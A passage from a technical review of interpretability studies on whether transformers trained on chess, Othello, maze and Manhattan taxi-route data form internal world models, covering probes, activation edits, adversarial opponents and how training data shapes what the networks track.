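An opponent playing random moves won 82 per cent of games against the network trained on high-quality games and 15 per cent against the Stockfish network. A variant of the strongest opponent, which maximised the total probability of all illegal replies, won 100 per cent against the first network and 64 per cent against the second.

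Yet on ordinary test games, the networks trained on the three largest sets chose legal moves at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

A network could also lose without making an illegal move, by predicting the end of a game that was not over. Such errors accounted for about half of the strongest opponent's wins against the network trained on 10 million random games. They also explain why the Lichess network did so badly against its own top-ranked moves. It wrongly predicted the end in 21 per cent of these games and made an illegal move in only 3 per cent. About 70 per cent of the Lichess training games stop early, usually because a player resigns, so predicting an early end fit its training data.

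The Lichess network's apparent fair robustness in the table depends on the openings. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test with random openings that were not in the training data. The strongest opponent's success rate rose from 39 per cent to 67 after 20 random moves, 79 after 40 and 86 after 60. The success rate of an opponent playing at random rose from 11 per cent to 24, 36 and 50.

The researchers conclude that the network has not learned the abstract rules of chess and usually avoids errors by playing moves that lead back to familiar positions. That is plausible, but the familiar openings had only ten moves, so the test changed the length of the opening as well as its style. Familiar openings of 40 or 60 moves would have separated the effects of length and style.

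No training game had more than 150 moves, and many networks also suddenly became unreliable in longer games. This was most obvious in those trained to predict every legal continuation. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the networks have no abstract board representation that is independent of game length. But these networks learn a separate code for each place in the move sequence, and training never adjusts the codes for places that no game reaches. A network could therefore represent the board well and still fail when it receives an untrained code. Balogh and Jelasity also trained networks of the LLaMA design, which encodes places differently, and some of these could still make legal moves after move 150.

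### The case against the probed board

None of this shows whether the networks use the board state that a probe can decode. Balogh and Jelasity offer four pieces of evidence that the networks mostly do not use it.

An opponent that tried to confuse the probe made it misread the board more often, but won fewer games than an opponent playing at random. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the first won 54 per cent and the second 67 per cent. If that network chose its moves from the board the probe decodes, corrupting that board should have been an effective way to cause illegal moves.

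Making the board easier to read did not help the network against its strongest opponent either. With the extra training objective, the probe's accuracy on the network trained on 10 million random games rose from 95.5 to 100.0 per cent, but the strongest opponent won 98 per cent of games, up from 97 per cent.

The researchers then checked whether the illegal moves provoked by the probe-confusing opponent would have been legal on the board that the probe read. If misreading the board causes illegal moves, most of these moves should have been legal on that board. For the next-token networks trained on the three largest sets, only 14 to 19 per cent were. With the extra objective, the share fell to between 2 and 5 per cent. In most cases, the network played an illegal move even though the probe's board was accurate enough to rule it out.

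The last piece of evidence compares two gradients. Let **x** be the activation vector after the last layer, *L*ᴮ the probe's error in reading the board, and *L*ᴹ the network's error in predicting the next token. The gradients

**g**ᴮ = ∂*L*ᴮ/∂**x** and **g**ᴹ = ∂*L*ᴹ/∂**x**

are the directions in which a small change to **x** would most increase each error. Balogh and Jelasity measured the angle between them by the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles:

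1 − (**g**ᴮ · **g**ᴹ) / (|**g**ᴮ| |**g**ᴹ|)

The average was between 0.97 and 1.00 for all 24 networks. The researchers conclude that reading the board and predicting the move depend on separate parts of the activation vector.

### Why the last layer is a poor place to test

All four results rely on probes that read the last layer, after which the network only has to score each token with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. The legality of a move depends on combinations of squares, which a weighted sum of facts about single squares cannot work out in general. A network that uses its board must therefore do so in earlier layers, and by the last layer it should already have scores for the moves, stored separately from any remaining board information. The gradients there should be at right angles whether or not the network used the board.

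The Othello results support this, since edits in the last two layers of Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer network had no effect. Testing only the last layer would also suggest that this network doesn't use its board state.

The gradient test has another problem in the networks trained to predict the next token. Their error depends on which legal move the player chose, and in a random game the board doesn't determine that choice. Even a network that derived the legal moves perfectly from its board would therefore have a gradient that mostly reflected the player's choice. The networks trained on all the legal continuations avoid this problem, but they still have the one with the last layer.

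The extra training objective has the same weakness. It rewards the network for making the board readable at the last layer, which the network can do without any earlier layer using the board to find moves. This training did not reduce illegal moves, so a readable board is not enough to prevent them, but the networks may still use the board they compute earlier.

The finding about illegal moves holds up better, because it shows that the network can predict an illegal move even when the decoded board is accurate. This could be because the network doesn't use the board, or because it uses the board but applies the rules badly.

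Balogh and Jelasity's classification of errors offers some support for the second. Only moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece clearly point to an incorrect representation of the board. In every network, the most common errors included choosing a piece that could not move, perhaps because the king was in check, and breaking more complicated rules, for example by jumping over a piece or moving the king next to the opposing king. The strongest opponent provoked these errors especially often. A network could represent every piece's position correctly and still make them, though an incorrect representation can cause them too.

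To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to edit the board state encoded in the middle layers and see whether the network's moves change. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit their networks' activations.

### Edits in maze-solving networks

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) made such edits outside Othello in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two six-layer transformers that find the shortest path through a small maze. The prompt lists every open passage in random order, each as a pair of neighbouring cells followed by a semicolon, and then gives the start and the goal. The network writes out the path one cell at a time. One network, nicknamed Stan, solved 96.6 per cent of mazes, and the other, Terry, solved 94.3 per cent.

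In the first layer of both networks, some attention heads copy information about the two cells of each passage to the semicolon after it. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns without labels to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then trained decision trees to identify which features show that a given passage exists. Terry had one feature for each passage, while Stan used a feature for each passage together with a general one active for all passages.

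The researchers tested these features by switching them on or off after the first layer. In one example, they switched on Terry's feature for a passage that was not in the prompt, and the network planned its path as though the passage existed. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's unedited version changed nothing, so switching on the feature caused the change in the path.

Adding passages worked better than removing them. In Stan, 35 per cent of additions worked and no removals did. The removals failed because the prompts for this test listed more passages than Stan had seen in training, and Stan cannot handle longer lists. This failure was unrelated to the features. When the researchers added a passage by an edit instead of in the prompt, Stan could sometimes plan with more passages than any training prompt had contained. So a network can fail on a long list even when its later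 layers could use the extra information, which weakens the inference from the chess networks' collapse after move 150.

The maze results also show that an edit can fail even when the feature it targets has a causal role, as the passages did. Earlier attempts to edit maze-solving networks with linear probes had not worked. Spies and colleagues suggest they failed because editing along a probe's single direction for a passage also disturbs the general feature in networks like Stan, so the edits did not match the way the network stored passages.

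However, mazes are an easier test of world models than Othello, because the prompt gives the whole maze and the network only has to join pairs of cells that are already listed together. Othello-GPT has to work out colours that are not in its list of moves. The maze edits therefore show that a transformer can use an internal map to plan a path, but not that it can infer a map from paths alone, as the taxi networks would have to.

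### How far edits work in chess

Chess models are a closer comparison to Balogh and Jelasity's networks. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games, using almost the same notation as Balogh and Jelasity. They could decode the board with linear probes most accurately around layers 7 and 8, well before the final layer.

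Like Karvonen, the researchers subtracted the probe's vector for the piece that the network was about to move. They measured how much of the network's probability went to moves that would be legal without that piece. The edit raised this share from 41.0 per cent to 88.8 per cent.

Two controls make this result more convincing. Adding a random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent for the probe's vector, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size. The researchers also added the network's own activation vector from six tokens later in the game. The network then put only 62.0 per cent of the probability on moves that were legal on the later board, and 55.0 per cent on moves that were legal on the original one. This suggests that even an activation vector from the network itself can disrupt the predictions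 if it carries too much besides the intended change.

Davis and colleagues also changed several squares at once. After White's pawn goes to e4 and Black's to d5, the network gave 75.8 per cent of its probability to capturing the black pawn. The researchers edited the activations to put that pawn back on d7 and move another black pawn from e7 to e5. On the edited board, White's e4 pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture. The network then gave almost no probability to moving it and 76 per cent to moving the pawn on d2.

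These results are strong evidence that the decoded board has a causal role in at least some chess networks. They don't refute Balogh and Jelasity's findings about their own networks, which were trained on different data. The researchers edited no position beyond the 35th token, so the results cover only the opening and early middlegame. Nobody has shown that the same edits work in the long and unusual games where the illegal moves are most frequent.

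The edits also left about 11 per cent of the probability on illegal moves. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones produced nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the strength of the edit must fall exponentially as the list of moves gets longer for the output to remain valid. Because the method needs this much adjustment, it may miss a causal role that exists.

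How well an edit works also depends on the tool used to make it. Davis and colleagues tried edits based on sparse autoencoders, the method that had worked in mazes, but the results were barely better than no edit. They think the autoencoders split the activations into parts that don't match the pieces and squares of chess. In Othello, edits based on linear probes have been reliable. Baldwin (2024) repeated them in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also got nearly perfect results.

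Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, object more generally that an edit based on a separately trained probe may not match how a network forms its predictions. Their alternative for language models changes the activations directly, without a probe, to make a chosen continuation more likely and the original one less likely. This is useful for controlling a model, but it can't replace the board edits as a test, because an edit designed to produce a certain output will tend to produce it whether or not the network has an internal state. The board edits are informative because the researchers specify a board and the rules of the game then determine which moves should follow.

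Davis and colleagues also compared activations from different games that reached the same position. These were more alike than activations from unrelated positions, by 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in the early layers and by more than 5 in some later ones. They take this as evidence that the network represents the position regardless of how it arose. But the activations were only similar, and the remaining differences could still affect the predictions, as the compression test showed in the taxi networks.

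### What each kind of evidence supports

If a probe clearly beats a baseline, the activations contain more information about the state than the baseline's inputs reveal. For Othello-GPT, this is good evidence that the network computes which discs flip, whether or not it uses the result.

Editing the board state encoded in a model's activations can show that the model uses it to predict moves, provided the new predictions are legal on the altered board and random changes of the same size have little effect. Even then, the model may also reach the same predictions in other ways, such as through the late-game shortcuts that Nanda and colleagues suspected in Othello-GPT.

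Balogh and Jelasity's negative results need more support. A failed probe attack, or a pair of gradients at right angles, would be much stronger evidence if the same test gave a positive result on a network known to use its state. Hazineh and colleagues' network would be suitable for this check.

An illegal move proves that a network is not sound, but it doesn't show whether the network lost track of the state or derived the wrong moves from the right state. The same uncertainty applies to the taxi networks. Vafa and colleagues' probe for the current intersection also read the last layer, so its accuracy cannot show whether the network uses that intersection to choose the next turn. Testing this would require editing the network's representation of the taxi's position.

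## Do wrong turns show a missing map?

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi's position inside the random-walk network. They conclude that the network contains an accurate map of Manhattan and gives illegal directions when it loses track of the taxi's position. Vafa and colleagues had concluded from the same network's routes that its map is incoherent. Either fault could produce the same wrong turns, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network.

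### A direction for every intersection

To find how the network represents an intersection *v*, the researchers collected its activation vectors from moments in training rides when the taxi was at *v*. They averaged these vectors to get **c**(*v*) and subtracted the overall mean **m**:

**u**(*v*) = **c**(*v*) − **m**

The rides through *v* have different origins, destinations and histories. Averaging cancels most of these differences, so **u**(*v*) mainly reflects the place itself. The researchers read the taxi's position at any moment by finding the average vector closest to the current activations. Unlike a trained probe, this method fits no weights, so it can do little to compute the position itself.

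It works best at layer 18 of 48, where it identifies the right intersection 99.7 per cent of the time on new rides. A trained linear probe reaches 98.1 per cent. Of the 4,497 intersections in a separate set of test rides, 99.6 per cent were decoded with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and the lowest accuracy for any intersection was 77.8 per cent.

The "teleportation" edit tests whether the network uses this position. Suppose the taxi is at *X*, one street south of its goal, so that the right move is N. Another intersection, *T*, lies one street west of the same goal, and from there the right move is E. At layer 11, the researchers change the activation vector **h** at the latest move:

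**h**′ = **h** + 1.5**u**(*T*) − 1.5**u**(*X*)

If the network chooses its turns from this position, the edit should change its top prediction from N to E. The test covered 24,877 scenes, with 4,202 different intersections as *T*. The edit worked in at least one scene for 99.3 per cent of the intersections, in more than half of the scenes for 94.0 per cent, and in every scene for 65.8 per cent. In a sample of 200 scenes, the network chose the move from *T* 93 per cent of the time after the edit, never without it, and 8 per cent of the time when the edit used random intersections instead.

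The edit shows that the network uses its position when navigation is easy, which a last-layer probe could not show. But each scene had only one move before it and one move left, whereas most of the network's errors come late in long rides.

### Does the map include the streets?

A map must contain both places and the connections between them, including which turns are legal at each intersection. The researchers fed the average vectors from layer 31 directly into the network's final scoring step and counted every move with a probability above 1 per cent as legal. This gave exactly the right set of moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections.

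The researchers ran two further tests to check whether the network represents where streets lead. In the steering test, they added the direction for one intersection to a short, neutral prompt, gave the network a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersection directions then grew most. The direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of the 8,934 streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent.

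The probing test used activations from ordinary rides. For each of the eight compass directions, a linear probe learned to predict where a move that way would take the taxi, whether or not the taxi made that move. The probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03 per cent with shuffled answers.

Geography could account for some of the probes' success. The intersection directions also encode latitude and longitude, with an *R*² of 0.988, and "one street north" is a similar shift in many parts of Manhattan. A probe that learned this shift could often find the next intersection without any record of the street. The steering test is less open to this objection because the network's own layers compute the result. But in a smaller network, the top-five steering score fell from 59.3 to 32.2 per cent late in training, while the probing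 score rose from 72.4 to 82.6 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat a high steering score as good evidence that a network encodes streets, but don't treat a low score as evidence that it doesn't.

### Finding the position and choosing a turn

The network could work out the taxi's position by replaying every turn from the origin, or by updating a recent position. To find out which, the researchers erased the position information from the activations at all earlier moves and tried to decode the current intersection. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, accuracy fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Keeping the most recent earlier position raised it to 60.0 per cent, keeping six raised it to 91.7, and keeping twenty to 99.2. When they instead erased the record of the earlier moves, accuracy was 99.0 per cent.

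The network relies on a window of recent positions combined with the latest move, so it depends less on any single estimate.

Knowing the position settles which turns are legal, but there are usually at least two. A separate signal, which the researchers call the "goal compass", favours the turn that leads towards the destination. To find it, they sorted activations into 16 groups by the bearing θ(*b*) of the goal, after removing the average for each intersection so that the groups would not simply reflect where the taxi was. From the group averages **μ**(*b*), they built two axes:

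**v**₁ = Σ cos θ(*b*) **μ**(*b*)

**v**₂ = Σ sin θ(*b*) **μ**(*b*)

Projecting the network's activations onto these axes gives a point on a plane, and the angle of that point is the estimated bearing. At layer 16, the median error was 18.1 degrees.

Setting this signal to a chosen bearing made the taxi go that way. After up to 12 moves, its overall heading was typically 18.1 degrees off the chosen one, while the best possible 12-move route would have been about 1 degree off. Removing the signal had a very different effect from disturbing the position. For goals 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides reaching the goal fell from 94 to 23 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal. Removing a random plane of the same size made no difference.

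Without its compass, the taxi model follows real streets to the wrong places. This shows that making legal turns and reaching the destination are separate abilities, which a single score for valid routes would combine. It also rules out the idea that the network produces legal turns only by recalling whole routes to a destination.

### How the network arrives at an illegal turn

The 4,516 intersection directions share a vector of 1,600 numbers, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1 degrees, and 90 per cent of the directions' variation lies in only 244 dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. It causes interference, which means that a signal for one feature also partly activates others.

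A little algebra shows when this interference matters. Scale all the directions to length 1, and let *T* be the true intersection and *L* a wrong one, with an angle θ between them. After subtracting the overall mean, the activation vector is

*w***u**(*T*) + **n**

where *w* is the strength of the position signal and **n** is everything else, at right angles to **u**(*T*). The true intersection scores *w*. The wrong one scores *w* cos θ + **n** · **u**(*L*), so it wins if

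**n** · **u**(*L*) > *w*(1 − cos θ)

A smaller contribution from **n** is therefore enough to make the model choose the wrong intersection when the signal is weaker or the angle is smaller. If cos θ is 0.65, that contribution must exceed 178 units when *w* is 509, the level that the researchers use to repair weak signals, but only 85 when *w* is 244.

The signal tends to strengthen as a ride goes on and to weaken with distance from the goal. It is also weaker after an unlikely route and at intersections whose directions overlap with many others. It drops sharply when a ride is both long and far from finished, which Beckmann and colleagues define as at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 still needed. Only 0.1 per cent of moments in ordinary rides fit this definition, and 5.4 per cent in the harder rides that Vafa and colleagues used for their map, but 57.4 per cent of the illegal turns in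 those harder rides happened at such moments.

It is unclear why distance weakens the signal. Replacing the destination in the prompt with one farther away, while keeping the taxi's position the same, weakened the signal in 87 per cent of cases. The researchers think the network learned this adjustment, but they don't know what it is for.

The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal turns by the state of the position signal just before each one. The table gives the median values for each group and for harmless slips. "Shared moves" measures how closely the legal moves at the wrong intersection match those at the true one. The last column shows how much of the probability of an illegal move disappeared when they removed the interference.

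| | Share of illegal turns | Signal strength | cos θ | Shared moves | Removed by clearing interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless slip | – | 360 | 0.65 | 1.00 | – |
| Fatal slip | 25% | 244 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | – | – | – | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | 171 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | 296 | – | – | 74% |

In a fatal slip, the strongest intersection is wrong but somewhat similar to the true one, while in full corruption it is almost unrelated. In a silent slip, the true intersection is still the strongest, but wrong ones active alongside it raise the probability of moves that are illegal at the taxi's real position. Give-up slips occur late in rides, when a signal for ending the ride is active far from the goal and the interference is unusually high. Most of the remaining illegal turns occurred because the researchers sampled moves at random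 according to their probabilities, which sometimes selected an unlikely move.

In another experiment, the researchers caused such errors deliberately. They took 400 states late in rides that were going well and pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the strongest setting, the network's top move became illegal in 48 per cent of cases, and all of these moves were legal at the edit's target intersection. Random edits of the same size produced illegal moves in at most 12 per cent of cases. This strongly supports the proposed mechanism, because false streets in the network's map would not explain why its errors fit the real streets at another intersection.

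### Intersections with the same exits

Most slips don't lead to an illegal turn. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups, each with the same legal moves, and averaged the directions in each group. For 91 per cent of intersections, the direction was closest to the average for their own group. They call this "affordance packing", after the psychological term for the actions a situation makes possible. Intersections near each other on the map also have similar directions, but the effect is weaker.

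When interference activates a wrong intersection, that intersection therefore probably has the same exits as the real one, so a turn that is legal there is also legal at the taxi's real position. The window of recent positions can then correct the error. On the harder rides, the most strongly activated intersection was wrong at 1.52 per cent of steps, and about two-thirds of these errors were corrected within five moves.

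The grouping probably starts because training rewards it. Two intersections with the same legal moves need similar predictions, so a network that can't yet tell them apart predicts only slightly worse by treating them alike. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training then preserves the grouping partly because it protects against slips. Their measurements fit this suggestion but don't test it separately.

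Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, had treated a similar tendency as a fault. They took sequence models trained to predict Othello moves and retrained them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but their legal moves often matched those on the true board, as if the models had recovered just enough of the board to find the next move. In tests on new tasks, models tended to treat different states alike when those states had the same legal next moves.

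The taxi network groups intersections that have the same exits, but it keeps the differences between them, since almost every intersection can be decoded. Confusing two intersections in a group doesn't make the next turn illegal. But their exits usually lead to different intersections, so an uncorrected mistake can cause an illegal turn a few moves later.

### The three behavioural tests again

Vafa and colleagues based their map of false streets on random pairs of intersections, which were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Beckmann and colleagues generated 20,000 rides between such pairs. The taxi reached its goal in 81 per cent of rides and turned where there was no street in 8.5 per cent, while the researchers could decode its true intersection 99 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues had counted about 20 per cent of the network's routes as invalid, but that figure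 probably also includes rides that ended in the wrong place or ran out of moves, which false streets would not explain.

The network makes these rides longer than necessary because it learned from random walks. Its routes wander, and can pass the goal and circle back. The researchers found a direction in the network's activations that controls this wandering. Subtracting that direction cut the average route from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest length, although slightly fewer rides then ended at the goal. Wandering uses up the 99 moves the network can handle and takes it into the region where its position signal is weak.

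Beckmann and colleagues used the harder version of the original detour test, with adversarial detours at three-quarters of turns. With the original code, 63.1 per cent of rides succeeded, compared with 51 per cent in the original results. The earlier figure has a standard error of 5 points, which suggests a sample of about 100 rides, so some of the gap may be chance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports 85 per cent for a smaller random-walk network with randomly chosen detours, but Beckmann and colleagues measured 77.5 per cent for that network on the harder version.

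A single forced turn did not noticeably weaken the position signal or increase the interference. Many forced turns together had a large effect, because the least likely legal turn nearly always leads away from the goal. By move 60, the taxi was typically about 30 moves from its destination. The network then made the same kinds of error as in the map test, and full corruption accounted for 49 per cent of these errors.

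The compression test results seem the hardest to reconcile with a good map, since a network with one should behave identically after two routes to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, and 94 failed. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes gave the correct shared intersection, so the failures had to arise later, during the continuations.

To test this, the researchers took two 12-move routes to each of 60 intersections and changed nothing except the destination.

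| Moves from the shared intersection to the goal | Typical length of continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 moves | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

The score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although both routes still gave the correct intersection in 419 of the 420 combinations. The strict scoring of longer continuations can't fully explain the drop, because the continuations in the last three rows are about equally long, but the score still falls from 0.700 to 0.167 as illegal turns become nearly eight times as frequent.

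The low original score therefore doesn't come from a failure to recognise the shared intersection. The score is still valid, because two routes to the same state should allow the same continuations all the way to a distant goal, and in this network they often do not.

### Supplying the correct position

If the network has a good map but makes wrong turns because it misrepresents the taxi's position, correcting that position should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the activation direction for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move.

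| | Before | After | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that succeed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

All three results improved, so losing the position is one cause of the failures. But more than a quarter of detour rides and almost a third of the compression pairs still failed. This may be because the edit strengthens the right signal without removing the interference, which can produce illegal turns even when the true intersection has the strongest signal. Some detour rides end in the wrong place without an illegal turn. The remaining failures might also come from errors in the map, which the street tests don't rule out. An experiment that both restored the signal and cleared the interference at every move would show how many failures remain.

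The comparison with other networks raises two further difficulties. Beckmann and colleagues applied their measurements to all three original taxi networks and to two smaller networks from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. One of the smaller networks learned in the usual way, and the other also learned to predict its own next internal state. In the table, an intersection counts as decoded if the reading is right at least 90 per cent of the time, and as usable if the teleportation edit works in more than half of its scenes.

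| Network | Decoded | Usable | Next intersection | Detour success | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% | 0.054 |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% | 0.523 |
| Random walks, small, next-state training | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 78.5% | 0.556 |

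On the harder rides, the ordinary small network activated a wrong intersection about a third as often as the large one, and it handled detours better, but their compression scores were nearly the same. If compression mainly measured how often a network loses track of its location, the small network should have scored higher.

The amount of overlap doesn't predict the errors either. Of the three random-walk networks, the small one with next-state training has the most tightly packed intersections, with an average angle of 42.2 degrees between nearest neighbours. Yet it slips only about a sixth as often as the large one. Overlap makes slips possible, but their frequency depends on how well a network maintains its signal. Training time may matter, because the small networks went through the data six times and the large one only once.

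### The networks trained on shortest paths

For the two networks trained on shortest paths, the original verdict holds up much better. Few of their intersections can be decoded from average activations, the edits seldom work reliably, and the networks complete almost no rides with the harder detours. The average vectors give the correct legal moves for only about a fifth of intersections. These networks do have a goal signal, and steering it sends the taxi in roughly the chosen direction, with an error of 23 to 26 degrees. They therefore seem to have learned which way to go much better than where the taxi is.

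The figure of 12.7 per cent could be misleadingly low, however, because it counts only intersections that the simple averaging method reads with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, this method was right 53.9 per cent of the time overall, while a trained probe was right 92.3 per cent of the time. The activations therefore contain the taxi's position, but in a form that the averages capture poorly.

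Edits tested whether the network uses the position in that other form. Those made with the probe's directions succeeded in only 20.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 35.5 per cent for the average directions and 2.5 per cent with no edit. Probes also generalised poorly to new places. When trained on some intersections and tested on others, they identified the current intersection about half the time, compared with over 99 per cent in the random-walk networks. Failed edits can't prove that the network doesn't use the position, as the maze experiments showed, but all the evidence from inside this network supports the same conclusion as its behaviour.

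### Which abilities come first

To see how these abilities develop, Beckmann and colleagues trained another small network on random walks and examined it at 12 points during training.

| | Step 1,500 | Step 10,000 | Step 45,000 | Step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 87% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Error when steering the goal signal | 24.6° | 19.4° | 19.1° | 18.3° |
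| Intersections decoded | 9% | 71% | 98% | 100% |
| Next intersection read correctly | 21% | 59% | 75% | 83% |
| Intersections closest to their own exit group | 87% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| Harder rides with no illegal turn | 3% | 49% | 87% | 95% |
| Detour rides that succeed | 4% | 29% | 60% | 77% |

The network first learned which moves were legal and which direction the goal was in. After 1,500 steps, the average vector for most intersections already led to the right set of moves. But hardly any of the harder rides stayed on the streets, because the network did not yet reliably track the taxi's location. Performance on these rides improved as intersections became decodable. The grouping of intersections by their exits grew stronger at first, then weakened as the network began to distinguish intersections within each group.

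This order supports the claim that the abilities to identify the legal moves, the position and the goal's direction are distinct. The order comes from a single training run, so other networks might acquire these abilities in a different order.

The same run showed a flaw in using compression alone. After 200 steps, the network scored 0.404 on compression, close to its final 0.484, although it avoided illegal turns on only 1.8 per cent of the harder rides. It treated two routes alike because it made the same mistakes after both. Vafa and colleagues had paired compression with distinction for a similar reason.

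### What a behavioural tester could reply

Beckmann and colleagues propose that researchers study a network's *world modelling*, the set of processes by which it represents an environment and uses that representation to act, instead of asking whether it *has* a world model. For a taxi network, this means asking separately whether it has learned the streets, can locate the taxi, can tell which turns are legal, and can choose among them. A network can be good at one of these and poor at another, and an error in a route doesn't show which one failed.

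Someone who tests behaviour could accept all of this and keep the original verdict. Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a world by the sequences a model accepts, and the random-walk network fails that definition whatever its activations contain. It also fails Balogh and Jelasity's weaker standard of soundness. The accurate map inside the network doesn't help a passenger if the network still chooses a turn where there is no street. The researchers could restore the signal only because they had their own map, which gave them the true position.

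The tester could also object to calling the failures "out of distribution", because the long rides follow the same streets and rules as the short ones. If the network applied a general rule for moving from one intersection to the next, a distant destination would not affect how well it tracks the taxi's position. But changing the destination weakens the position signal, which suggests that the network has not fully separated facts about the city from patterns it learned from typical rides.

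But Vafa and colleagues also made a claim about the network's internals when they called its implicit map incoherent. For the random-walk network, that claim now looks wrong, or at least much too strong.

The two problems would also need different fixes. A network with false streets would need to relearn the streets, while one that loses track of its position should improve with practice at tracking it. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on long rides with distant goals, which are almost absent from the current data. If a modest number of these rides greatly reduced illegal turns, including on streets the new rides never used, it would be hard to argue that the network had lacked a map.

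## What training leads a model to keep track of

The taxi network trained on random walks has an accurate internal map, while the two trained on shortest paths do not. In Othello, the network trained on random games passes nearly every test, while the one trained on championship games loses track of the board. Researchers who reach opposite conclusions may therefore sometimes be describing different models, each of which keeps track of what was useful in its training.

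### What the next-token loss rewards

Nearly all of these networks learn by predicting the next token. Let *P* be the true probabilities of the next token after a given list, and *p* the network's probabilities. The average loss at that point is

−Σ *P*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) = *H*(*P*) + *D*(*P* ‖ *p*)

*H*(*P*) is the uncertainty that no network can remove. *D* measures how far *p* is from *P*, and is zero only when they match. So if two states have the same next-token probabilities, a network can treat them alike at that point without increasing its loss.

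What a model learns to track depends on its training data, as the invented map of six intersections shows. P, R and T lie above U, V and X, with one-way streets running east and south. Suppose rides can now start anywhere but still end at X, and the upper row is faster, so the shortest route from R is always E, S.

| Intersection | Legal turns | Next turn on shortest paths | Next turn on random walks |
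|---|---|---|---|
| R | E, S | always E | E or S, equally often |
| U | E | always E | always E |

On shortest paths, a network can confuse R with U and still predict the next turn perfectly. Confusing them on random walks increases the loss. If R and U come up equally often, the best single prediction for both is E with probability 3/4 and S with probability 1/4, which gives an average loss of 0.81 bits. A network that distinguishes R from U has a loss of 0.50 bits, so training favors distinguishing them.

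Training on shortest paths does reward the distinction one move later. A turn east takes the taxi from R to T, where the next turn is S, but from U to V, where the next turn is E. But a transformer can look back at the origin in the list and work out the difference when it needs it. A recurrent network has only its current state, so it must carry the difference forward. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* argues that this is why ordinary training doesn't push a transformer to summarise the past at every step. A transformer may still do so, as the random-walk taxi network does with its running position.

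No shortest route to X uses the street from R to V, so the data contain no evidence that the street exists, and a better loss could not make up for that. Expert Othello games have a similar gap because they leave out bad moves as well as illegal ones. In random games, every legal move has a chance of being played, so a mistake about almost any disc can eventually lead to a wrong prediction.

### Random walks and shortest paths on a small grid

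*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on four-by-four grids, using the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Each list alternated between places and directions, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The 16 places had new two-letter names in each list, so the networks could not store one map in their weights, as a taxi network can, and had to work out a new map each time.

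| Network | What it reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk | a random walk of 120 steps | every next direction and place |
| Shortest-path | a walk that visits each place once, then a start and a goal | the shortest path between them |
| Hybrid | a random walk of 10 to 50 steps, then a start and a goal | the shortest path between them |

The hybrid is the shortest-path network after further training on the new lists.

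To find out when the networks stop relying on the record of directions, the researchers set the activations at all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer. They kept the place names and the latest direction, and measured what the network could still do. The random-walk network had to complete loops. After north, west, south and east, for example, it should name the starting place.

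For loops of four to 12 steps, removing the directions in the early layers left accuracy near zero, but removing them at layer 8 or later left it at 100 per cent. By then the network had apparently moved the information into its representations of the places. A linear probe supports this, as it read a place's coordinates best at layer 8, with an *R*² of 0.93. On the much easier task of going one step out and back, accuracy reached 100 per cent by layer 2. Several attention heads in layer 1 attend to the place before last, which is all that this task requires.

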